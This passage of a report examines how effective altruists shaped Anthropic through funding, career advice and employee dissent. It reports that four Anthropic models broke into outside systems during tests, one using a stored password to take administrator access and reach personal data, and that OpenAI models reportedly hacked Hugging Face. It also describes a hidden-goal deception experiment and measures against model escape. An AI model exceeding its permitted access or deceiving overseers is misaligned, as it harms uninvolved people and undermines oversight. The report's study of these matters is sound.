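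The early investors got little formal power in return. In mid-2023, investors from the first round could choose one of Anthropic's four board members. Tallinn did not want the seat himself and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had once run Yudkowsky's research institute, because he wanted someone who shared his worries. Two years after Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board, one of his colleagues sat on the board of its competitor. Once Anthropic reached certain milestones, the right to fill Muehlhauser's seat would pass to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company.

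None of the four directors represented investors from the round that FTX had led. By then FTX had collapsed, and its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. At the price of the 2026 listing, the same shares would have been worth roughly $37 billion. The estate's job was to repay FTX's creditors, so it had a strong reason to sell to the highest bidders, regardless of their views on AI risk.

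*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying it had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026. The rounds led by Tallinn and Bankman-Fried make up 0.5% of that. Tallinn had hoped to displace investors who didn't care, but his investment mostly helped Anthropic survive until it could attract them.

### The argument for building it

People who fear a technology need a good reason to start a company that advances it. The founders' case has four premises:

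1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
2. Researchers need access to the most capable models to learn how to make them safe.
3. A careful company that succeeds commercially can push its rivals to be careful too, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top."
4. The gains in research and industry norms outweigh the harm of adding a competitor.

The case for founding Anthropic could hold if either its research were valuable enough or rivals copied its example. But it fails if the extra competition does more harm than the research and the example do good.

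Amodei still makes this argument. In a September 2026 essay, he wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless. The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker* notes that Anthropic released a new version of one of its most powerful models days later.

### Would someone else have built it?

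The founders had done a lot to make powerful AI likely before they left OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao writes in her history of the company that in 2019 Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer at once, when leading university laboratories considered ten chips a luxury. Many colleagues found the idea absurd, and some argued for growing the models gradually. Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale as fast as possible and then hold the model back to give itself time to make it safe.

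OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. In response, DeepMind moved more of its resources to language models, and Google's head of research proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model. Google's leaders refused until ChatGPT frightened them more than two years later. Hao concludes that no other company would have spent so much on scaling so early.

Her conclusion is plausible but impossible to prove. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design the GPT models are based on, and some of them wanted to build larger versions, so somebody would probably have built something like GPT-3 within a few years. Even if so, the timing matters a lot, because those years could have been valuable to people working on safety.

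The premise of inevitability was much stronger by January 2021. OpenAI had shown that scaling worked, published the method and secured Microsoft's funding, and Anthropic's founders could not undo any of that by not starting a company. Inevitability is therefore a fairly good defence of founding Anthropic, but a poor defence of building GPT-3, which many of the same people had done.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

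Kaplan told Vox that safety research is "very, very bottlenecked" by the difficulty of running experiments on the most capable models. Vox watched his colleague Evan Hubinger plan such an experiment. Hubinger wanted to build a version of Claude with a public goal, such as answering helpfully, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Researchers would then train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards a model for answers people prefer, and check whether the hidden goal survived. Kaplan warned him not to assume the result, because training might remove simple deception just because it is inefficient.

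Nobody could have settled that question by reasoning alone, and researchers would learn little about deception from a model too weak to deceive anyone. Researchers who own the model can also retrain it however they like, while outsiders are usually limited to the access a company gives them. The premise is therefore right about some research, but a safety company does not necessarily need the best model on the market. A model a year behind the leaders would have been good enough for many experiments, though not for studying dangers that had only just appeared.

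Anthropic reported that safety took 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It also told investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff. The 6% is an imperfect measure of its safety effort, because a useful safety experiment may need many good researchers and few chips. Still, if the main reason for building frontier models were to study them, one would expect the share to be higher.

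Safety tests can also do harm. Four of Anthropic's models got into outside computer systems during safety evaluations because a testing partner had left them connected to the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). One model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed its settings and reached an individual's personal data. The people whose systems were broken into had not agreed to take part in the tests. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight.

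### Do rivals copy a careful company?

Anthropic's scaling policy, a published rule linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have, is the practice other companies are most likely to have copied. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published similar documents after Anthropic did. Publishing a document demands little of a company, so product delays are a better test of whether Anthropic is careful when caution hurts its business.

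Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. It said it wanted to do more safety testing and avoid starting a dangerous race. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and got the customers and fame that Anthropic might have had. The delay looks like a sacrifice, even if the company did not know how large it would be. But rivals did not copy it and the race began anyway, so the delay gave the world a few extra months at most.

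In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company at first limited access to organisations that would use it for defence. A version with more safeguards went on general release in June. Replying to a critic of Anthropic's safety record, Amodei later claimed that the delay had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." No outsider has checked the estimate. Withholding the model from most customers plausibly cost Anthropic some revenue, though announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also helps to advertise it.

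Anthropic also disclosed that it had paused training of its next flagship model for more than a month, and warned investors that such pauses could reduce its revenue and weaken its position against competitors. This is weaker evidence of concern for the public, because the company paused to protect the model and its other intellectual property from theft, which a company indifferent to safety would also want to do.

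OpenAI has also held back. It paused some training in 2026, and in September it shelved a new model after poor results in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). That could be an effect of the race to the top, but OpenAI had a strong reason to slow down regardless of what Anthropic had done, because its models had recently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

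### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Anthropic's founders, like OpenAI's, started an AI company because they distrusted the existing ones. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had created OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google, DeepMind's new owner, with advanced AI. The Amodeis then left OpenAI because they did not trust Altman. Each group may have been right about the people it distrusted, but the result was three frontier companies. People can easily and honestly believe they are more careful than their competitors, even when those competitors believe the same about themselves. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar told CNN that effective altruists sometimes make the mistake of "thinking that doing good is all about them."

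The founders' plan for Anthropic also resembled Amodei's plan for GPT-3, which was to get ahead and use the time to make the models safe. Amodei never got that time at OpenAI, because the company started selling access to GPT-3 within about a year of his proposal. Anthropic's founders could reply that Altman made that decision and that they now control their own releases. They do have more control, but they also face more competition than OpenAI did in 2020.

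Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that new models bring in customers and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to keep up with competitors. Thezvi reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that its core business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors. Anthropic warns that rivals will beat it if it fails.

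The company's contracts make slowing down harder still. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years, according to the Los Angeles Times. It has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of those agreements. It owes $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon whether or not it uses the computers. In June 2026 it still had more than $130 billion of the money it had raised, but it can only meet commitments this large by selling far more AI than it does now, so a long pause would be very expensive.

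This does not show how much faster the whole industry has moved. If Anthropic had never existed, many of its engineers would have worked on models at OpenAI or Google, and some of its chips would have gone to rivals. But OpenAI would have faced one fewer serious competitor for customers, and by 2026 that competitor had overtaken it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic probably did speed up the industry, especially after it launched its coding assistant, Claude Code, in 2025, but no one knows whether it brought dangerous AI forward by weeks or by years.

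### Tallinn's second thoughts

By April 2023 Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, had just published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. Neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories he had funded signed it. Clark said that Anthropic had a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor, complaining that people at the companies worried in private but avoided acting in public. He still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be doing such work. He now wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies could use to train a model.

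He doubted that goodwill could be relied on. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he described the companies as being in a "cutthroat" race and said they "don't really have much free will," because each has to release its best model quickly to keep money coming in. If he is right, the good intentions of the people in charge make little difference. He added that his institute had set a six-month limit in its letter partly to make it obvious that no pause would happen unless governments stepped in.

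The delayed release of Mythos made Tallinn a little more hopeful. He called it the first serious counterexample to his view that companies will not regulate themselves, and thought it might relieve the pressure on other companies. When Hsu asked whether he had played a part in the decision, Tallinn said not directly, because individual stakeholders had lost influence as the board grew and events moved too fast to follow from out of town. Hsu also suggested that Tallinn has a permanent observer's seat on the board, but had got this from an AI model, and Tallinn did not confirm it. If Tallinn's money contributed to the decision, it did so through his choice of which founders to back in 2021, when he led Anthropic's first funding round.

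### What would count as evidence

The most useful evidence about Anthropic's effect on its rivals is probably in their internal records. Emails showing that OpenAI or Google moved up a launch because a new Claude model was coming would support the critics, especially if staff had asked for more time to test. A memo showing that managers decided to delay a profitable product because Anthropic had delayed one would support the founders. Musk's lawsuit has already made public many private messages from inside OpenAI, so such records could plausibly appear.

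Release dates could provide some evidence in the meantime. If companies that build a model as good at hacking as Mythos also limit who can use it, before a law or an accident forces them to, the race to the top becomes more believable. If they release it to everyone and Anthropic shortens its own delays in response, Tallinn's original worry about proliferation will look right.

Anthropic's research needs a separate test. If other companies adopted a safety method that Anthropic developed on Claude, that would count in Anthropic's favour only if neither university researchers with smaller models nor Anthropic's own researchers, working at OpenAI instead, would have found it at about the same time.

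## Careers as a channel: advising people to work in AI companies

Many more people in effective altruism could apply for a job at an AI company than could lead an investment round, as Jaan Tallinn did. The movement finds students who worry about AI, trains them and introduces them to employers, including the frontier AI companies. 80,000 Hours recommends some jobs at those companies and advises against most of the others.

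### From student group to job offer

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the AI safety community grows and shares ideas, opens with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group and reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Reading online forums about AI and the future of humanity convinces her to make AI risk her career. She takes a job building large language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. The study argues that people like her carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

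University groups can greatly increase the number of students who enter AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, though they easily fall apart without strong organisers. Conferences and workshops introduce newcomers to researchers, and fellowships pay them to try the work. 80,000 Hours also offers free one-to-one advice and a job board. Kasewa, one of its advisers, says in *Sudhanshu Kasewa's quick takes* that he has spoken to about 1,400 people.

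The MATS fellowship brings people especially close to the companies. Fellows work for 12 weeks under a mentor, who may come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or a nonprofit, and receive a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. A mentor from Anthropic can therefore observe a fellow's work for 12 weeks before Anthropic has to decide whether to hire them.

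MATS says it has trained 446 fellows in four years and that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. These figures cover nonprofits, universities and governments as well as companies. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that in one group of 36 fellows who stayed on for an extension, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that three alumni said they were instead working on making AI more capable. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, though one of the two described the job as both alignment and pretraining. All these programmes depend on alumni answering surveys, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that the 123 people who answered a 2025 survey were disproportionately engaged and successful.

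A 2023 survey by one of the field's main funders gives better evidence than alumni counts of whether the programmes changed people's careers. It asked people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's team supported. University groups came up most often, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and EA conferences at 12%. Respondents could name anything, and some named their partner, so the result is fairly good evidence that the programmes influence careers. But people can misjudge what influenced them, and a student who credits her campus group might have found the field a year later without it.

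Recruiting through a close community also has drawbacks. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recounts criticism that AI safety's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism have made the field ideologically uniform and shut out people outside those communities. When the same circle teaches a student what to worry about, trains her and recommends her for a job, nobody involved has much reason to question the shared assumptions. Checks by outsiders would help, but they seem to be rare. Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim. The study was a small pilot with a single reviewer, so the true share could be well above zero.

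### What 80,000 Hours recommends

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published a review of jobs at frontier AI companies, now titled *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Its overall recommendation has always been "it's complicated", but the advice has become more cautious.

For a related article, 80,000 Hours had asked the 22 people it thought best informed, who it knew held a range of views, whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also make AI more capable. Eleven replied, and they disagreed. One pointed out that about 6,000 authors had attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to their number but might learn enough to lead a new area of safety work. But longtermists consider even a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction enormously important, so they should not dismiss 1/6,000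 of the effort behind a technology that might cause extinction.

80,000 Hours drew on two follow-up surveys for the later version. It chose which experts to survey, so the results show that well-informed people it trusted disagreed, but not which of them were right.

In the 2023 version of its advice, 80,000 Hours called broadly advancing AI capabilities "probably harmful" but thought that many jobs that did this, especially junior ones, would be harmless or even beneficial. It guessed that it should sometimes recommend them. It listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance and security among the main benefits, and was unsure whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic was the best choice.

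By May 2024, events had made 80,000 Hours more worried about these companies, and it decided to rewrite its advice (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024). OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman and lost the fight that followed, and several senior safety staff had just resigned. In the new version, 80,000 Hours said that the "overwhelming majority" of jobs at frontier companies probably speed up the development of dangerous AI. It advised readers to avoid jobs making models more powerful, and also jobs in sales, marketing, fundraising, human resources and operations, unless they trusted the company enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed.

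It still favoured four kinds of work: technical safety research, some governance research and advocacy, writing and carrying out policies for releasing models safely, and information security. A person in one of these jobs might reduce risk even if the company increased it. For example, protecting a powerful model from theft is probably useful even if its owner is irresponsible, whereas improving the owner's public image is useful only if the owner deserves it. The case for governance work is less clear, because the staff who do it help a company shape the rules that will bind it and its competitors.

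80,000 Hours also wrote in the new version that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to work there. This was a considerable retreat from the inside strategy, since it now recommended jobs mainly for the work an employee would do and treated any influence over managers as a bonus.

80,000 Hours disclosed a conflict of interest in a footnote. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. The advice doesn't read like an advertisement for either company, but the connection is relevant to readers comparing employers.

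### The dispute over OpenAI's vacancies

In the summer of 2024, critics on the community's forums asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI's vacancies altogether. They argued that safety staff kept leaving the company and that it had threatened to take back departing employees' shares. They also doubted that a job's title guaranteed what work the person hired would do. 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings down to jobs directly in safety and information security. It kept those, arguing that it was not endorsing an employer by listing a job.

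The critics had a point about job titles. 80,000 Hours itself had heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try for other roles instead. The claim about endorsement is also a little too convenient. Readers trust the job board because 80,000 Hours selects the listings, and OpenAI could benefit from that trust, much as Hoffman thought it had benefited from Open Philanthropy's grant.

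But removing 80,000 Hours' last OpenAI listings would probably have done more harm than good. OpenAI could find salespeople without them. The people most likely to miss a vacancy would have been safety-minded applicants, and the company had just lost many of its safety staff.

### Would someone else have done the job?

Whether a job does good depends partly on who would otherwise have taken it. A simple formula puts the main considerations together:

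**Net effect = (S − Sᵣ) − (A − Aᵣ) + D + L**

S is the value of the safety work a person would do in the job, and Sᵣ is the value of the safety work her replacement would do, meaning the person the company would hire if she said no. A and Aᵣ are the harm each would cause by accelerating dangerous AI. D is the good she would do by donating some of her pay, and L is the good she would do later with the skills, contacts and reputation she gained.

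Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company offers an engineer a job on its safety team. She would do safety work worth 10 points, and her replacement would do work worth 6. Well-behaved models are easier to sell, so her work would also cause 6 points of harm by speeding up AI development, while her less productive replacement would cause 3. Her donations and later influence would add 1 point each. The net effect of taking the job is 4 − 3 + 2, or +3, so she should consider it. The table shows how the net effect changes when one assumption changes at a time.

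| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Safety added | Acceleration added | Donations and later influence | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | +4 | −3 | +2 | **+3** |
| Her replacement would be just as good at safety | 0 | −3 | +2 | **−1** |
| Acceleration is three times as harmful | +4 | −9 | +2 | **−3** |
| The job changes her values, and her later influence is worth −4 | +4 | −3 | −3 | **−2** |
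| The company would have left the job empty | +10 | −6 | +2 | **+6** |

Three of the four changes reverse the answer, and she can't measure any of them. She probably won't even know who would replace her.

The assumption about replacement matters even more for jobs that make models more capable. Suppose someone takes such a job, does no safety work, and causes 20 points of harm. Her replacement would have caused 18, and her donations and later influence do 3 points of good. The net effect is +1, which makes a harmful job look slightly beneficial. If the company would not have found anyone else, the net effect is −17.

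80,000 Hours thinks it is a weak excuse to say that someone else would take a harmful job anyway. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that AI companies are short of talent, so another good applicant probably increases the total work they get done. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense case against doing work you believe is harmful, even if someone else would do it.

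Applicants for these jobs should want some evidence before assuming that, if they didn't take the job, someone else would do the same harm but less good. That could be true if the replacement is an equally skilled engineer with no interest in safety, but it is also the most flattering assumption an applicant could make. Knowing who else reached the final interview would be one kind of evidence.

80,000 Hours considers it a reasonable rule to avoid work that mainly speeds up AI development, but it takes seriously two arguments that such work might not be harmful. The first is that if computer chips keep improving while AI research slows down, researchers could later make a sudden leap by using far more computing power, and the world would have less time to adapt. The second is that, as some people think, a responsible company should move quickly to stay ahead of reckless ones.

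Even if the answer is positive, the engineer might do more good elsewhere. Government institutes, universities and nonprofits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, also hire safety researchers. If she could add 5 points at one of them, she would do 2 points less good by taking the company job.

### Research the companies would fund anyway

Safety researchers add least when they do work that a company already wants for commercial reasons. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 by type of research. It also considered whether each type would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

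Better ways of training models on human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers. This research helps control models, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their owners, so a company has good reason to pay for it. Another 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what is happening inside a model. Only one paper involved building deliberately deceptive models to see whether safety techniques work on them, and none covered the dangers of many AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to pursue either subject, or to design systems that are safe from the start.

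A researcher who joins a company to improve human feedback is therefore easier to replace than one who persuades it to study deception. Evan Hubinger's experiment at Anthropic, which gave Claude a hidden goal, was of the neglected kind. It is some evidence that a motivated employee can get a company to do research its incentives do not favour. But the count leaves out unpublished work, and it ends in mid-2024, so it may not describe what the companies neglect now.

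### Ten people in an indifferent company

If replacements matter this much, a safety-minded person may make the most difference where few colleagues share her concerns. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to limit the damage an untrustworthy AI could do. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a company that is racing to build powerful AI and whose concern about the dangers is mostly talk. Ten of its employees are seriously worried about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

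The ten cannot give orders. At best, they can make it easier for the company to tolerate them than to fire them. Their safety measures must therefore use few resources and hardly affect anyone else's work, or managers will reverse them. Within those limits, they could add safeguards against a model escaping, collect evidence of danger to show their managers, or do alignment research. People outside the company could help by developing methods simple enough for ten people to implement.

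Shlegeris concludes that "ten is much better than zero" and wants every major AI developer to have at least some staff like this. In the comments, he said that, depending on people's skills, he usually advises them against leaving a company with very few safety staff. He said one more person would add much less at Anthropic, where many people would already try to put reasonable safety measures in place, though it could still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

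Several commenters thought he was too optimistic. He imagined the ten having 3% of the company's computing power, although they might make up only 1% of about 1,000 researchers. A commenter with experience at Google guessed 0.3%, because a company would give less to work it didn't value. OpenAI's record supports the lower guess, since it publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team that reportedly never got it. The same commenter thought 0.3% would still be enough for some useful work, but doubted that the ten could do much without making somebody else's job harder. In a large company, even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting people. The commenter did think the ten could check records of how staff had used the models, which wouldn't hold anyone up.

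The argument for having ten safety researchers rather than none still holds if their budget is smaller, but it depends more on who the ten are. The commenter with experience at Google doubted that ten chosen at random would accomplish much, and someone who replied to him agreed that at least some of them would need unusual drive and political skill.

### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Two of Open Philanthropy's best-known thinkers went to work at Anthropic. By Shlegeris's argument, that is the company where one more safety-minded employee makes the least difference to how well it applies safety measures.

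Karnofsky went first to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. According to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, he planned to study which AI capabilities could make a global catastrophe more likely, how to spot them early and what protective measures they would require. A company has to answer the same questions when it writes a scaling policy, so his later move to Anthropic let him continue much the same work at a company that builds the models. His marriage makes it hard for outsiders to see the move as an independent judgement of the company.

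Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy in the autumn of 2025 after nearly seven years and explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He was joining Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. He thought his background suited him unusually well, and after years of writing about AI companies from the outside, he wanted to see how they worked. He conceded that the work might not address the main danger, because better instructions won't help much if the hard part is getting AI systems to follow instructions at all.

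Carlsmith thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future, and said no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He still thought Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He also thought a person could do good inside a harmful organisation, so his decision did not depend entirely on being right about Anthropic.

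Carlsmith and his critics raised the concern that Anthropic already employs a large share of the AI safety community's talent. Its employees may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise it, and many might be more useful in government or at another company. Carlsmith accepted that these were real drawbacks but joined anyway, because he thought the particular job at Anthropic suited him better than work anywhere else. That reasoning seems defensible for someone with his unusual background, but it would be much less convincing from an ordinary software engineer.

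Outsiders might also take Carlsmith's move to Anthropic as a sign that the company is safe. He tried to prevent this by publishing his disagreements with it, including that he would probably push harder for regulation than Anthropic had. But the news that a prominent person worried about AI risk has joined Anthropic will reach more people than his reservations.

The most damaging objection came from a commenter who believed that many Anthropic employees already agreed with Carlsmith about the dangers, but saw little sign of their views in the company's lobbying. If so, these employees have had little influence on Anthropic's policy work, and there is little reason to expect one more to change that.

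Another commenter asked what would persuade Carlsmith that Anthropic should drop out of the race, and quoted Karnofsky's answer to a similar question. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, had said that no level of capability would be enough on its own to make him stop. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause would lead governments and competitors to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on. That question is sensible, but a company can nearly always argue that its competitors would carry on, so a company that followed his answer would rarely have to stop.

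### Shares, secrecy and changing your mind

Frontier companies pay partly in shares and often reward people for staying longer. 80,000 Hours notes that some employees stay after they think they should leave, a problem commonly called "golden handcuffs." A commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000.

Another commenter asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking shares at all. His work on Claude's character might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe, and acting on that conclusion could cost him a lot of money. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He decided to accept the shares and reconsider later, partly because he could donate some of the money and partly because he wanted security, freedom and the means to help his family. His answer was unusually candid, but shares become harder to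 give up as they rise in value.

An Anthropic employee said his shares had almost no effect on his judgement, since he never thought about them when he argued for costly safety measures. Somebody correctly replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. One good argument for employees holding shares was that an employee who tells colleagues they should all accept a loss for the sake of safety may be more persuasive if she stands to lose money too.

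Employees also learn things they can't repeat. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he started. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he may write freely about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said that losing the ability to write as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. Most recruits are less prominent and probably can't negotiate such terms. Until May 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' financial interests to get them to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or disclosing that they had signed. Having worked at an AI company can also count against people who later apply for jobs in government or at independent testing groups, particularly if they still own shares.

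The hardest risk for a person to notice is that working at an AI company will change her views. Some of the experts 80,000 Hours spoke to warned that people should always assume their surroundings affect them. A researcher could come to care less about safety because her colleagues care less about it, without hearing any argument she would have accepted beforehand. But colleagues sometimes have good arguments, and being persuaded by those would feel much the same to her.

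80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends outside the company, stay in touch with the wider safety community and be ready to quit. In 2023 it also suggested saving enough to live on for six to twelve months. Savings are the most dependable of these precautions because they remain available after a person's views have changed. Friends in the safety community help less if many of them have joined the same company.

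Writing down your views before you start also helps. Carlsmith had published his for years, so if he later becomes much less worried about misalignment, readers can compare his reasons with what he wrote in 2025. He refused to promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, which is reasonable because keeping that promise would have meant ignoring even good arguments.

By 2026, 80,000 Hours was also advising people who already worked at AI companies. Its *What should you do next?* tells employees of frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon." They could lose that influence if companies automate their own research, since a threat to resign has little effect once the company no longer needs the employee. 80,000 Hours gives three examples of people from OpenAI who used their position well. Current employees objected to the company's political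 activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. After leaving OpenAI, Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded a forecasting group and co-wrote the influential *AI 2027* report.

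## Employee dissent: the OpenAI resignations of 2024 and the industry letter of 2026

In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned within hours of each other, and one of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the company was neglecting safety. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help make a slowdown possible. Leike, by then at Anthropic, signed it too. The protests of 2024 changed how OpenAI treated people who left, but did not get its safety researchers more computing power. The 2026 letter had far more signatures and the support of several bosses, which makes its effect harder to judge.

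### The Superalignment team

OpenAI created the team in July 2023, under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It gave the team four years to do this and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

That promise was smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI was acquiring computing power very quickly. If its supply doubled every year (a hypothetical rate), 20% of the 2023 supply would be 10% of the total after one year and just over 1% after four. OpenAI also didn't say how much the team would get in any year.

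Even so, the team reportedly never came close to getting it. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. When Leike left, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He joined Anthropic later that month, so he was hardly neutral, but Fortune's sources described the same problem.

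Sutskever's departure got more attention but is weaker evidence. He had voted to fire Sam Altman six months earlier, which was reason enough to leave, and he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its work to other groups.

That summer Altman said OpenAI was committed to spending at least 20% of its computing power on safety across the whole company. This was a different promise, because company-wide safety work includes teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, which OpenAI has to do anyway to sell the chatbot. OpenAI could therefore keep the new promise without giving anything extra to research on controlling superhuman AI, and outsiders had no way to check.

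### The exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales in which staff turned shares into cash, so even people who kept their shares might be unable to sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo quit in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth, and the New York Times valued his shares at roughly $1.7 million. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to say how much he had given up. Vox published the agreement's terms in May, days after Leike and Sutskever left.

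Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then obtained company documents containing the clause and his signature. Whether or not he had read them, the threat had kept people quiet even though OpenAI never carried it out. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promise. It later let former staff sell shares on the same terms as current staff.

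In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Six of them withheld their names. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that stop people criticising them over risks.
2. Employees would have an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
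3. Companies would let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other ways of reporting had failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first demand. In October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns, which included an anonymous hotline. It did not accept the fourth demand, which was to protect employees who publicly disclose confidential information after other ways of reporting have failed. A company has some reason to resist this, since an employee could misjudge when the other ways had failed and reveal useful secrets to competitors. But without that protection, managers who ignore a warning can also punish the employee who takes it further.

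### Why a company listens to its staff

OpenAI conceded on the shares but not on the chips, and bargaining theory helps explain why. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020), who worked at a Cambridge research centre co-founded by Jaan Tallinn, analysed earlier protests by AI researchers. He used a standard definition of bargaining power as the ability to inflict losses on the other side by refusing to agree, and to withstand your own losses from refusing.

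By that definition, AI researchers were in a strong position. Few people could do their jobs, with estimates of the global talent pool running from about 22,000 to 300,000. Their employers' products needed constant maintenance, so a company could not run for long with only a few staff. The researchers' threats to leave were also believable. In one small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. But hardly any AI researchers belonged to a union, and non-disclosure agreements often kept them quiet even after they left.

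The best example was Google's Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. It became public in March 2018, and in April about 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing it. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October it also withdrew from bidding for a large military cloud contract. Belfield thought that companies like Google, which depend on the public using their products, were easier to pressure than companies like Palantir, which sells to a few large clients.

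The victory was real but limited. Other contractors, including Palantir, kept working on Maven. Within months of the protest, Google employees were also fighting a secret plan to build a censored search engine for China. Two of them complained that opposing one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In 2025 Google removed from its principles the promise not to build AI for weapons.

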